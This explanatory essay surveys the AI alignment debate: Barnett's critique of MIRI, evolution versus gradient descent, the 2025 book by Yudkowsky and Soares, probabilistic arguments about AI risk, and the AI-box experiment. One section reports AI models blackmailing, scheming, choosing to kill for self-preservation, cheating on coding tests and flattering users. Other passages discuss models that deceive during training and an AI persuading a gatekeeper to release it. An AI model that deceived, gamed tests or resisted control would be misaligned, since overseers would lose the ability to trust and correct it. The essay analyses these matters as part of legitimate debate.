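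By 2023 people could talk to language models that seemed to have this common sense. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he meant instead of what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought MIRI's researchers should now expect alignment to be easier than they had before.

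Barnett's argument separates understanding human values, giving people judgments they can use, and caring about those values. An AI could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. Barnett called the problem of getting usable judgments from it the value identification problem. Even an AI that gave good judgments might not care about the values behind them.

| Ability | Did MIRI expect this to be hard? (Barnett's view) | Did GPT-4 have it? (Barnett's view) |
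|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | No | Yes |
| Telling people which outcomes are good | Yes | Nearly as well as an average person |
| Caring about those outcomes | Yes | He didn't claim that it did |

Barnett supported the middle row with MIRI's own writing. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk on giving smarter-than-human AI the right objectives, Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett also quoted a page from the website Arbital about a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return its value to humans. According to that page, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" of value identification, and nobody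 had found a workable proposal for one by 2017.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgments. He distinguished what an AI predicts from what it prefers. In his view, complexity matters because everything in a complicated wish has to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting in a single yes-or-no fact. If a goal had to be right in k independent yes-or-no details, a random guess would succeed with probability

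2^(−k),

or about one in a million for 20 details. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and much of the discussion was about who had said what.

#### Asking the model what is good

A commenter suggested that programmers could replace the long list of details with a brief instruction telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. A sceptic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a brief instruction, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know enough about its plans, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the plans.

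Another commenter restated the problem as how long a goal's description must be for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. The description can be short even when the goal is complicated, just as a page number is much shorter than the page. But other goals also have short descriptions. "Do what these people value" and "do whatever earns a high score" might both produce good results in training, and developers need the system to learn the first.

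Defenders of MIRI explained why this might go wrong. One argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A mistake in someone's reasoning about psychology will probably affect their reasoning about economics, but someone who doesn't care about human welfare can still be good at astrophysics. A critic replied that developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise unkind behaviour just as they penalise wrong answers.

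The defender answered with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, and believes that doing what its makers want will help it do so. Such an AI would do as well in training as one that shared its makers' goal. The critic saw no reason to expect training to produce it, because developers control every adjustment and can keep correcting smaller and smaller mistakes. The defender had shown that good behaviour in training doesn't prove that an AI has good goals, but neither of them had a way to estimate how often an AI that behaved well in training would have bad ones.

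#### What the essay claims

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to describe what people value, and that its example is not about an AI. The amount of information is still relevant to AI because it affects what designers must get a machine to want.

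The essay mostly supports Yudkowsky. The Pump has no mind, so its failure can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand people. He also wrote in 2007 that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish". But the note plays down the connection with AI. The essay discusses genies of increasing intelligence and compares writing a wish to programming a chess computer. One LessWrong reader called it implausible to deny that the story was a parable about AI.

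Barnett's reading also has support in the text. Yudkowsky tells the user, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," which places the problem in how the user described the goal. He considers a full description hopeless because nobody can foresee every plan the genie might choose. A model such as GPT-4 might get around that obstacle by judging each plan as it comes up, without a list written in advance. If the system acts on those judgments, its users may not need to put an entire morality into words.

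In a review of his post a year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point without relying on MIRI's past views. He wrote that around 2015, many LessWrong users expected developers to give an AI a slightly wrong goal, which the AI would then pursue to the letter. Language models usually follow instructions as their users intend.

That is good evidence against expecting literal-minded behaviour from present systems, but weaker evidence about more powerful ones, for the same reason that the firefighter's rescue stops being the likely outcome when the Pump's settings become more extreme. The commenter VojtaKovarik agreed that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful AIs care robustly enough to keep doing so under much more pressure to get results. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that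 nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without filtering inputs or outputs.

On MIRI's side, Bensinger conceded that its introduction to corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) should have been more explicit about "inner alignment" (getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers chose). Barnett quotes a MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's admitting that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early. But MIRI had distinguished between understanding and caring years before GPT-4. In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might not pursue them, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable do not give up contraception.

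### From taste buds to trained machines

In *An Alien God*, one of the essays on evolution, Yudkowsky tells readers to stop imagining evolution as a designer with good intentions. A gene spreads because its effects lead to more copies of it. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out, and no easier death has evolved because it wouldn't affect how many offspring they have. The human retina has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerves, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer could fix this by redesigning all the parts at once, but no single mutation can do that, and an animal with a half-redesigned eye would be blind.

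*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* applies this to what animals want. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. Taste buds haven't changed, so people still like ice cream even when it harms their health. Someone whose only goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people who care only about reproducing, as it could in principle have done. Such people would eat because food helps them reproduce and would have no interest in sex with contraception. His answer is that long before any animal could plan far ahead, evolution had built brains that rewarded behaviour associated with reproduction, such as eating fatty food. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these existing rewards. Nobody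 had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Evolution had selected only for reproduction, but it gave humans many separate desires, which the essay calls "a thousand shards of desire", instead of a single desire to reproduce.

At first Yudkowsky used these essays mainly against people who wanted to fit human values into one formula. The essays gained a second use as researchers began to train AI systems instead of programming them by hand. Developers, like evolution, select for results. If many sets of motives would produce those results in training, the system might acquire motives other than the intended ones, and nobody would notice until it had new abilities or faced new circumstances. Scott Alexander makes this connection in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, where he discusses evolution alongside "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that training produces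 and that pursue goals of their own. He writes that evolution gave him hunger, and that he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

#### How gradient descent differs

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all of a network's adjustable numbers, θ, by the rule

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ).

L measures how badly the network does on the training examples, ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network had only one number, θ, and L was (θ − 3)². If θ were 5, the slope would be 4, and with η = 0.1 the new value would be 4.6, which is closer to 3, where L is lowest. Large models have billions of these numbers, and each step can change any of them.

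Evolution has much less control over a brain than people have over a neural network they train. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The resulting motives are unsurprisingly hard to predict, but people can infer little from this about what happens when they train the network directly.

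Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like learning within one person's life than like evolution, because gradient descent and lifetime learning both act directly on the network that produces behaviour. In their example, someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. The example favours their argument, since many people abandon what their parents taught them. Still, upbringing predicts a person's values much better than the theory of natural selection does.

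A commenter on Barnett's 2023 post made a related objection and linked to Nora Belrose's essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". The commenter called AI systems white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them, and thought that the brain's innate reward system already aligns people with survival and seldom fails badly. Someone replied that being able to read the numbers in a network doesn't mean understanding how they produce its answers. The white-box claim and the reply are both true. Gradient descent can use the numbers to improve behaviour even if no human understands them, but checking whether a system is honest requires some understanding of how it works.

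Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) attacks another use of the comparison, as evidence for a "sharp left turn", or sudden jump in an AI's abilities. People who expect one often argue that evolution produced human minds whose abilities soon grew far faster than evolution could have improved them, and that training might do the same with AI. Pope answers that each generation of animals learns a great deal, but most of that knowledge is lost when the animals die. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critical reply, he thinks human abilities jumped because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned.

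According to the same reply, explaining one jump doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, and a similar standard would rule out most historical comparisons. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history. Pope was writing about abilities, so even if his explanation of the jump is right, an AI could still learn the wrong goals gradually. But the difference he describes also matters for goals, because evolution can't correct the goals an animal develops during its life, whereas gradient descent changes the system that has the goals.

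#### How much of the argument survives

Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* makes the comparison between evolution and AI training weaker than the examples suggest. He attributes the mismatch to evolution's inability to redesign a whole system at once and to the limits of early brains, which could use only short-term rewards and had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal. A language model, by contrast, has already learned about honesty and kindness from human writing before its developers train it to be helpful, so training may be able to use concepts the model already has. Yudkowsky also says that a human engineer would have made fitness an explicit goal, because engineers can plan ahead.

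Like evolution, gradient descent doesn't work the way an engineer does. It changes a network's numbers to improve a score, and developers can't type a goal into the finished system. The argument that different motives can earn the same score doesn't depend on evolution, because it applies to any method that evaluates a system only by its behaviour. Evolution is an example of this happening, but it works too differently from gradient descent to show how often training would fail.

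### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares use both arguments in their 2025 book. They write, in passages that Barnett and colleagues quote, that there will be no simple relationship between what AI executives imagine they are commanding and what training rewards, or between training and the motives that develop. They add that an AI may act on those motives in new ways as it becomes more powerful. The first gap, between what people imagine they are asking for and what they reward, is the problem of the Outcome Pump. The others resemble the path from taste buds to ice cream, an example the book uses alongside the peacock's tail to show how unpredictable the results of selection can be. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

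That claim is much stronger than the 2007 essays can support. They show that a goal can be hard to specify and that selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another. Near-certainty would also require evidence about how AI training usually turns out.

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers almost no evidence. In the chapter with the main argument, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words on an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real systems. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

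#### The behaviour of real models

The closest thing to evidence that they found was in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of behaviour as signs that AI systems have "alien drives":

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
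- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also consider such behaviour rare, because most conversations with chatbots contain none of it.

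They are right that the list is poor evidence of *alien* motives, but motives can be dangerous without being alien. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the article wrote that a superintelligent human might also cause a disaster, because people have selfish preferences that others don't share. The coding example is closer to the wishes essay than to either theory of drives. If a program checks only whether code passes its tests, a model can earn the reward by passing them without solving the problem the developers wanted solved.

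Yudkowsky and Soares give less weight to friendly behaviour, which they think is weak evidence of a chatbot's motives because companies train chatbots until they say friendly things. Barnett and colleagues answer that someone could dismiss any kindness this way. They say a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

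The comparison leaves out that nobody trained the colleague to offer cookies. Behaviour that a company has rewarded is weaker evidence of a model's motives than behaviour that persists despite training. But if blackmail is evidence of danger, friendly behaviour must be some evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a test would reveal blackmail in 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Seeing blackmail raises the probability of dangerous goals to 75%, so seeing none must lower it, in this case to about 33%. Yudkowsky taught this principle in the Sequences as the conservation of expected evidence.

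#### One try

The book also argues that developers will have only one chance to align a superintelligence. They can test their methods while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but those methods must still work once it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between these two levels of ability. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when developers could notice and correct problems.

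In their appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons that will roast their owners once mature, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know whether raising dragons slowly would make them safer, because dragons don't exist. Language models, they say, did become much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and fixed problems.

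That record shows that developers can correct faults they can see. A commenter on the article argued that some of the worst faults might not appear until a system is very capable, because present models aren't clever enough to sustain a long deception during training. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a weaker model, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Slow progress gives developers more time to find a dangerous goal, but the extra time helps only if the goal affects something they can observe before the system can resist them.

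## Rules for weighing arguments in the alignment debate

Many people who argue about AI risk have read the Sequences, and they use Yudkowsky's rules of reasoning against one another and sometimes against him. They object that a forecast has too many steps, or that it ignores how similar events turned out. They ask whether good behaviour by an AI counts as evidence, and they accuse each other of bias.

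### Burdensome details

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the lesson of the Linda experiment to predictions about technology. Added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. He imagines a futurist who describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement, and asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. Evidence that a nanotechnological war is likely does not support the detail about China.

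In a 1981 experiment, 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funds for local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky thinks they averaged the two claims when they should have counted each as a cost. He measures the cost in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the cuts cost one bit (1/2) and the support costs four (1/16), the two together cost five (1/32). Long arguments mislead people in the same way. Eight steps with a probability of 80% each may all seem safe, but

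0.8⁸ ≈ 17%.

Only the details that a prediction depends on lower its probability. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Burdensome Details*, details that nobody makes a claim about "can be summed over". Someone who predicts a war without saying who will start it can add up the chances of each country starting one. Nate Soares has described an AI whose nanomachines spread into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. That is improbable as a forecast, but if he means it as one example of what a superhuman engineer could do, showing that the nanomachines wouldn't work rules out only that example.

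### Steps or alternatives

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for AI risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
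3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities and got about 5%, which is what six premises at about 61% each would give. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

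Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, which again came to about 5%. Soares gave those premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that much of the gap came from Carlsmith's method, through what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they will give each one something like 50%. The product is then about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Soares's example of the fallacy was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and given him very little chance.

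Multiplying the steps is not itself a mistake. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it doesn't require the steps to be independent. But each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened, and Soares thinks people fail to raise the later ones enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly, in which case each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing. If they handle it well, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. The actual chance that all three fail is

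0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The first failure is a sign that people are handling AI badly, so the chance that the second safeguard fails rises from 50% to 82%.

In his replies to the review, Carlsmith agreed that common causes matter, but said that some arguments do have many steps. Someone predicting that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should multiply the probabilities. He thought the case for AI risk needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with when AI arrives.

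Soares also thought that catastrophe could come by routes the premises leave out. An author who multiplies the steps in one route has to add the probability of all the others:

P(catastrophe) = P(by the named steps) + P(by any other route).

Carlsmith doubted that other routes made up close to half of the total. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5%, still far below 77%. Soares himself thought that such a large gap must reflect real disagreement about AI, so the form of the argument can explain only part of it.

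#### What has to go right

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival requires a long series of things to go right. He was replying to people who thought he was predicting a long series of unlikely misfortunes. A leading organisation must have a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its technology from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

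MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI's abilities. AI might quickly overtake human scientists because it is faster, or because it is better at mathematics, and any one such advantage could be sufficient. If there were five advantages, each with an independent 30% chance of being sufficient, the chance that at least one was would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

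These arguments have the same weakness as Carlsmith's. If three things must go right and all depend on how competent people are, the chance of survival could be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Similarly, if science advances only as fast as physical experiments allow, that one fact might cancel several of AI's advantages. Soares raised the objection himself and agreed that the chance of survival is greater than the product of his steps' probabilities. He was still pessimistic because he thought the world was incompetent, as he believed the US response to COVID had shown. His estimate therefore depends more on that judgment than on the length of his list. A commenter called titotal also pointed out that Soares had never stated as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

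Asking whether the outcome could still happen if one step failed is a better check than counting the steps. Soares offered Carlsmith a sample argument in which survival needs 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity would have some chance even without one of these. The same check applies to Carlsmith's second premise, because someone might build a dangerous system without a strong incentive, for example out of scientific curiosity.

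Accusing someone of the multiple-stage fallacy is useful when the accuser says which probability is too low and why. Otherwise, people could use the accusation to dismiss any low estimate that has several steps.

### Lists that leave something out

In *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (October 2025), a LessWrong user criticizes the error they consider the worst of those common among rationalists and effective altruists. The error, which they call "Exhaustive Free Association", is to rule out A, B, C and D, fail to think of anything else, and conclude that nothing else is possible.

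In one example, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, took part in a tournament on catastrophic risks. According to the post, they considered whether AI could kill everyone with a pandemic, nuclear war or chemical weapons, decided that none would work, and gave a very low probability. They had not considered, for instance, that an AI in control of all industry might heat the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product.

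A participant in the tournament remembered it differently, saying that most of the superforecasters had tried to imagine how AI could become powerful enough to attempt such a thing. Most could not think of a way, so they never got as far as listing weapons. That may also be a failure of imagination, but a longer list of weapons would not correct it. Another commenter suggested listing what people need to live, such as farmland and breathable air, and then asking whether AI could take each away. The commenter thought AI agents might buy up farmland for data centres, but was less sure whether they could outbid humanity for all of it.

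Pessimists about AI risk can make the same mistake as the sceptical superforecasters. Someone who finds a flaw in every known method of alignment and concludes that no method will work has assumed that the list is complete. Soares makes some allowance for what the list may be missing, since most of his hope is for a surprise he hasn't thought of.

The post ends with a warning that its own label is "a rather general counter-argument", since almost any list might be incomplete. A person can answer it by showing that the list covers every case, as mathematicians do in some proofs. They can also rely on experience of similar cases, as someone who has been to many parties can when listing what a party needs.

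### The outside view

Yudkowsky recommends relying on similar cases when planning a project, a method forecasters call the outside view. In late 2008 he and Robin Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about whether this method could settle how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, which made whole economies grow faster without letting one small group take over. Yudkowsky thought the arrival of human intelligence was a closer comparison, and that no economic record covered a machine that could redesign itself.

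With so few precedents, the forecast depends almost entirely on which ones a person counts. Under Laplace's rule, which gave 5/7 for the red balls, the chance of an AI takeover is (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25% if the cases are farming and industry, neither of which led to a takeover. If the only case is the human species, which did come to dominate other species, the chance is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 67%. LessWrong users call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own.

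In a similar exchange with Carlsmith, Soares argued that an AI with 90% of the understanding needed to build nanomachines would not have 90% of their power, so its abilities could jump suddenly. Carlsmith answered that planes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903 and took years before they could cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded when Soares said that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers could achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds could not.

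They also disagreed about how people would react to a serious but survivable AI disaster. Soares expected people to learn nothing, because even COVID had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Both examples are relevant, and neither man had a rule for deciding which of them an AI disaster would resemble.

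*The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* suggests in a footnote that we trust the outside view when a new case belongs to one obvious class, or at least to one that is clearly the most specific. For example, we can predict more about a Honda by treating it as a car than as a mode of transport. But a horse is both a herbivore and a mode of transport, and the two classes suggest different things about it. Advanced AI is more like the horse, since it is a new technology and might also be something like a new species.

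When reference classes conflict, people have to ask which features produced the earlier results. Carlsmith does this with the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI might control the fate of humans. He replies that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. He still finds the comparison suggestive, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. Similarly, Hanson's precedents would be better evidence with a reason to think that AI's gains will spread as farming's did, and Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that they won't.

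*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology. It concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. Judging him by his record is a reasonable use of the outside view for someone deciding how far to defer to him. But the critic has to choose which predictions to count, and even a bad record wouldn't show which step of his argument about AI is wrong.

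### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky begins *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. If the accused had led a wicked life, that was proof of guilt. If she had led a good life, that was also proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky's objection is that a good life and a wicked one cannot both raise the probability of guilt. For a claim H and a possible observation E,

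P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

As with the mammograms, the estimates after each possible result have to average out to the prior.

Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to the worry that present training methods leave AI models with dangerous goals. They think a certain test would reveal bad behaviour 80% of the time if the worry is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Bad behaviour then raises their estimate to

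(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 52%,

and good behaviour lowers it to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 21%.

Good behaviour changes the estimate more because it was less expected.

In their dispute with Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares give blackmail much more weight than friendliness. This can be consistent with the rule, but only if they expected bad behaviour to be rare even in dangerous models. Suppose the test reveals bad behaviour in 5% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. Someone who starts out 40% confident that a model is dangerous would go up to 77% after seeing bad behaviour, but down only to 39% after not seeing it. Barnett and colleagues themselves say such behaviour is rare, which makes this defence easier.

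But people who rely on this defence can't also say that a dangerous model's behaviour usually reveals the danger. Small reductions in the estimate also add up, so 100 independent tests in which a model behaved well would lower it from 40% to about 1%. The pessimists' best answer is that the tests are not independent, because a model that can pass one test by deception may be able to pass them all that way. If Barnett and colleagues count kindness as evidence of safety, they must also count blackmail as evidence against it.

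The same rule helps with a broader complaint. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers claims that AI will destroy humanity unfalsifiable and therefore closer to religion than to science. Carlsmith's claims can be refuted, since he chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether they came true. Instead of waiting that long, people could say before each test which result would lower their estimate of the risk. Someone who explains a model's good behaviour by saying that it knew it was in a test should also say what they would have concluded if it had misbehaved. If they would have concluded that the model was dangerous either way, they are reasoning like the judges Spee described.

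The rule still allows people to change their minds a great deal. Carlsmith did not break it by raising his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, because he may have learned something new. He would have broken it only if he had expected in 2021 that his estimate would, on average, go up, since he should then have raised it immediately.

### Naming an opponent's bias

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that people who learn about biases may use them as weapons against whoever disagrees with them. People on both sides of a later argument about how to influence AI policy used them this way. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* argues that people who work for radical change often seem sloppy and out of touch with reality, and act as "soldiers" for their side. It adds that the advantages of working as a moderate are not in themselves strong reasons to think that moderates are right.

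In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people selected for believing moderate-sounding things. His two examples, both from 2021, were Carlsmith's 5% estimate and a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050. He added that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on its own plans.

Someone who checked the report found that this was wrong. The 80% was the probability that there would be strong incentives to build the particular systems Carlsmith had defined, by the time people could build them. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The person who corrected him also thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and would have given the premise 90% or 95%. Another user offered to bet on the premise, with spending of $1 billion a year as the test, but the two couldn't agree on what counted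 as a strong incentive. The report gave little indication of what did, so part of the dispute was about wording.

Others discussed whether Carlsmith's error should have been obvious in 2021. One participant argued that calling something obvious after the event adds nothing to having predicted it, and can lead readers to misremember what they used to think. A defender of Yudkowsky compared the report to a mathematical proof that everyone accepts until someone finds a counterexample. The flaw was there all along, the defender argued, and people can learn from asking why they missed it.

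The comparison works only if there is a counterexample, and no event so far has shown that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 was too low. Critics can still find a mistake in how Carlsmith reached the number, but they have to examine his premises, as Soares did, rather than attribute the number to a wish to sound moderate.

A charge of bias can help someone who has no time to examine the arguments. If a person would have said 5% whatever the evidence was, their estimate isn't evidence about the risk. But their bias doesn't show that the risk is higher, either. The same is true of a radical who would have said 90% regardless. Both accusations could be correct, and a reader would still have to work through Carlsmith's premises and Soares's list to find out how dangerous AI is.

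## "Do the impossible" and heroic responsibility

Someone who concludes from those premises that AI is dangerous still has to decide how much to do about it. In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote three essays about problems that look hopeless. He returned to the subject in HPMOR, where Harry describes "heroic responsibility". Some readers say these ideas got them to attempt things they would have avoided, while others describe guilt and exhaustion.

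### Two meanings of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". Sometimes people can prove that a thing can't be done, such as building a perpetual motion machine out of gears. More often they mean that they can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky admits that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. In such cases, he thinks people may find a way after studying the subject for a year or two.

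Yudkowsky's main example is his own career. When he first decided to work on AI, he expected it to take millions of programmers and 40 years. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for an AI that could improve itself, and Brian Atkins, who had just sold an internet company, asked whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky said no. A year or two later he heard about open-source software and decided that a small organisation could at least do the preliminary work, which is how his institute began. He later called that strategy "entirely wrong", but by then the problem had started to look slightly less impossible to him.

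The harder people have looked for a solution without finding one, the less likely it is that one exists. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and five minutes' thought would solve 1% of solvable problems. Finding nothing in five minutes lowers the chance only to 49.7%. If years of work by many people would solve 80% of solvable problems, their failure lowers it to about 17%. Yudkowsky is right that a snap judgment is poor evidence, but a long record of failure is better evidence. Seventeen years after the essay, he was still deeply pessimistic about aligning AI in his book with Soares, so by his own account the problem had not become much easier.

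When Yudkowsky first posted the essay, Phil Goetz commented that science began when some philosophers gave up on "impossible" problems and chose ones they had a chance of solving, which eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones too. This is a good reason to start with small problems when there is plenty of time, but Yudkowsky feared that someone would build a dangerous AI before this approach could succeed.

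Yudkowsky wrote that most people should stick to the possible, and that even someone with exceptional talent could spend years on a seemingly impossible problem and fail.

### Four kinds of effort

The other two essays are "Make an Extraordinary Effort" and "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" Yudkowsky ranks four attitudes and names the first two in Japanese.

| Attitude | What it asks of a person | Why it may not be enough |
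|---|---|---|
| *Tsuyoku naritai*, "I want to become stronger" | Keep improving on past failures | Improvement may come too slowly |
| *Isshokenmei*, a desperate effort | Try as if one's life were at stake | The person may only put more work into familiar methods |
| An extraordinary effort | Try something untaught and uncomfortable | A person can make the effort and still not solve the problem |
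| Doing the impossible | Aim at the result, not at having tried | It is very stressful, and the person may still lose |

A desperate effort might help someone lift a heavier weight than usual, but to lift a truck they have to think of something new. Yudkowsky considers trying something new more dangerous, because straining too hard may tear a muscle, while a bad idea for moving a truck could blow it up and kill bystanders. He advises people to break rules only when they have an overwhelmingly good reason.

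Yudkowsky thought AI needed this sort of effort because people kept treating the expected outcome as settled. They told him work on Friendly AI was futile because profit-seeking corporations or the military would build the first AIs. He wondered why they didn't think of trying for a different outcome. Others advised him to get a doctorate and publish ordinary papers first, which he thought would take at least ten years. He pinned his hopes on a small, privately funded project, a "brain in a box in a basement".

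The people who expected corporations to build powerful AI were right, since large companies now make the leading systems. Safety research wasn't futile, though, because companies can also use a method for making AI safe. One reader saw a conflict between Yudkowsky's wish for people to take risks and his belief that Friendly AI had to work perfectly the first time. Someone replied that if a single slip with a sword would take off a leg, a beginner should practise with a toy one.

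#### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky's illustration of doing the impossible began with people who asked why researchers couldn't keep an AI isolated on a computer. He answered that a superintelligent AI would talk someone into letting it out. When one of them said that no words could do this, he offered to test the claim. He would play the AI in a text conversation, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who could refuse to release it for as long as they liked. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, he would pay them $10. Both agreed never to reveal what they had said.

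He won that game and then a second one, for $20. People began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, so he played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped. He wrote that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose, and that losing "wrecked" him for two days.

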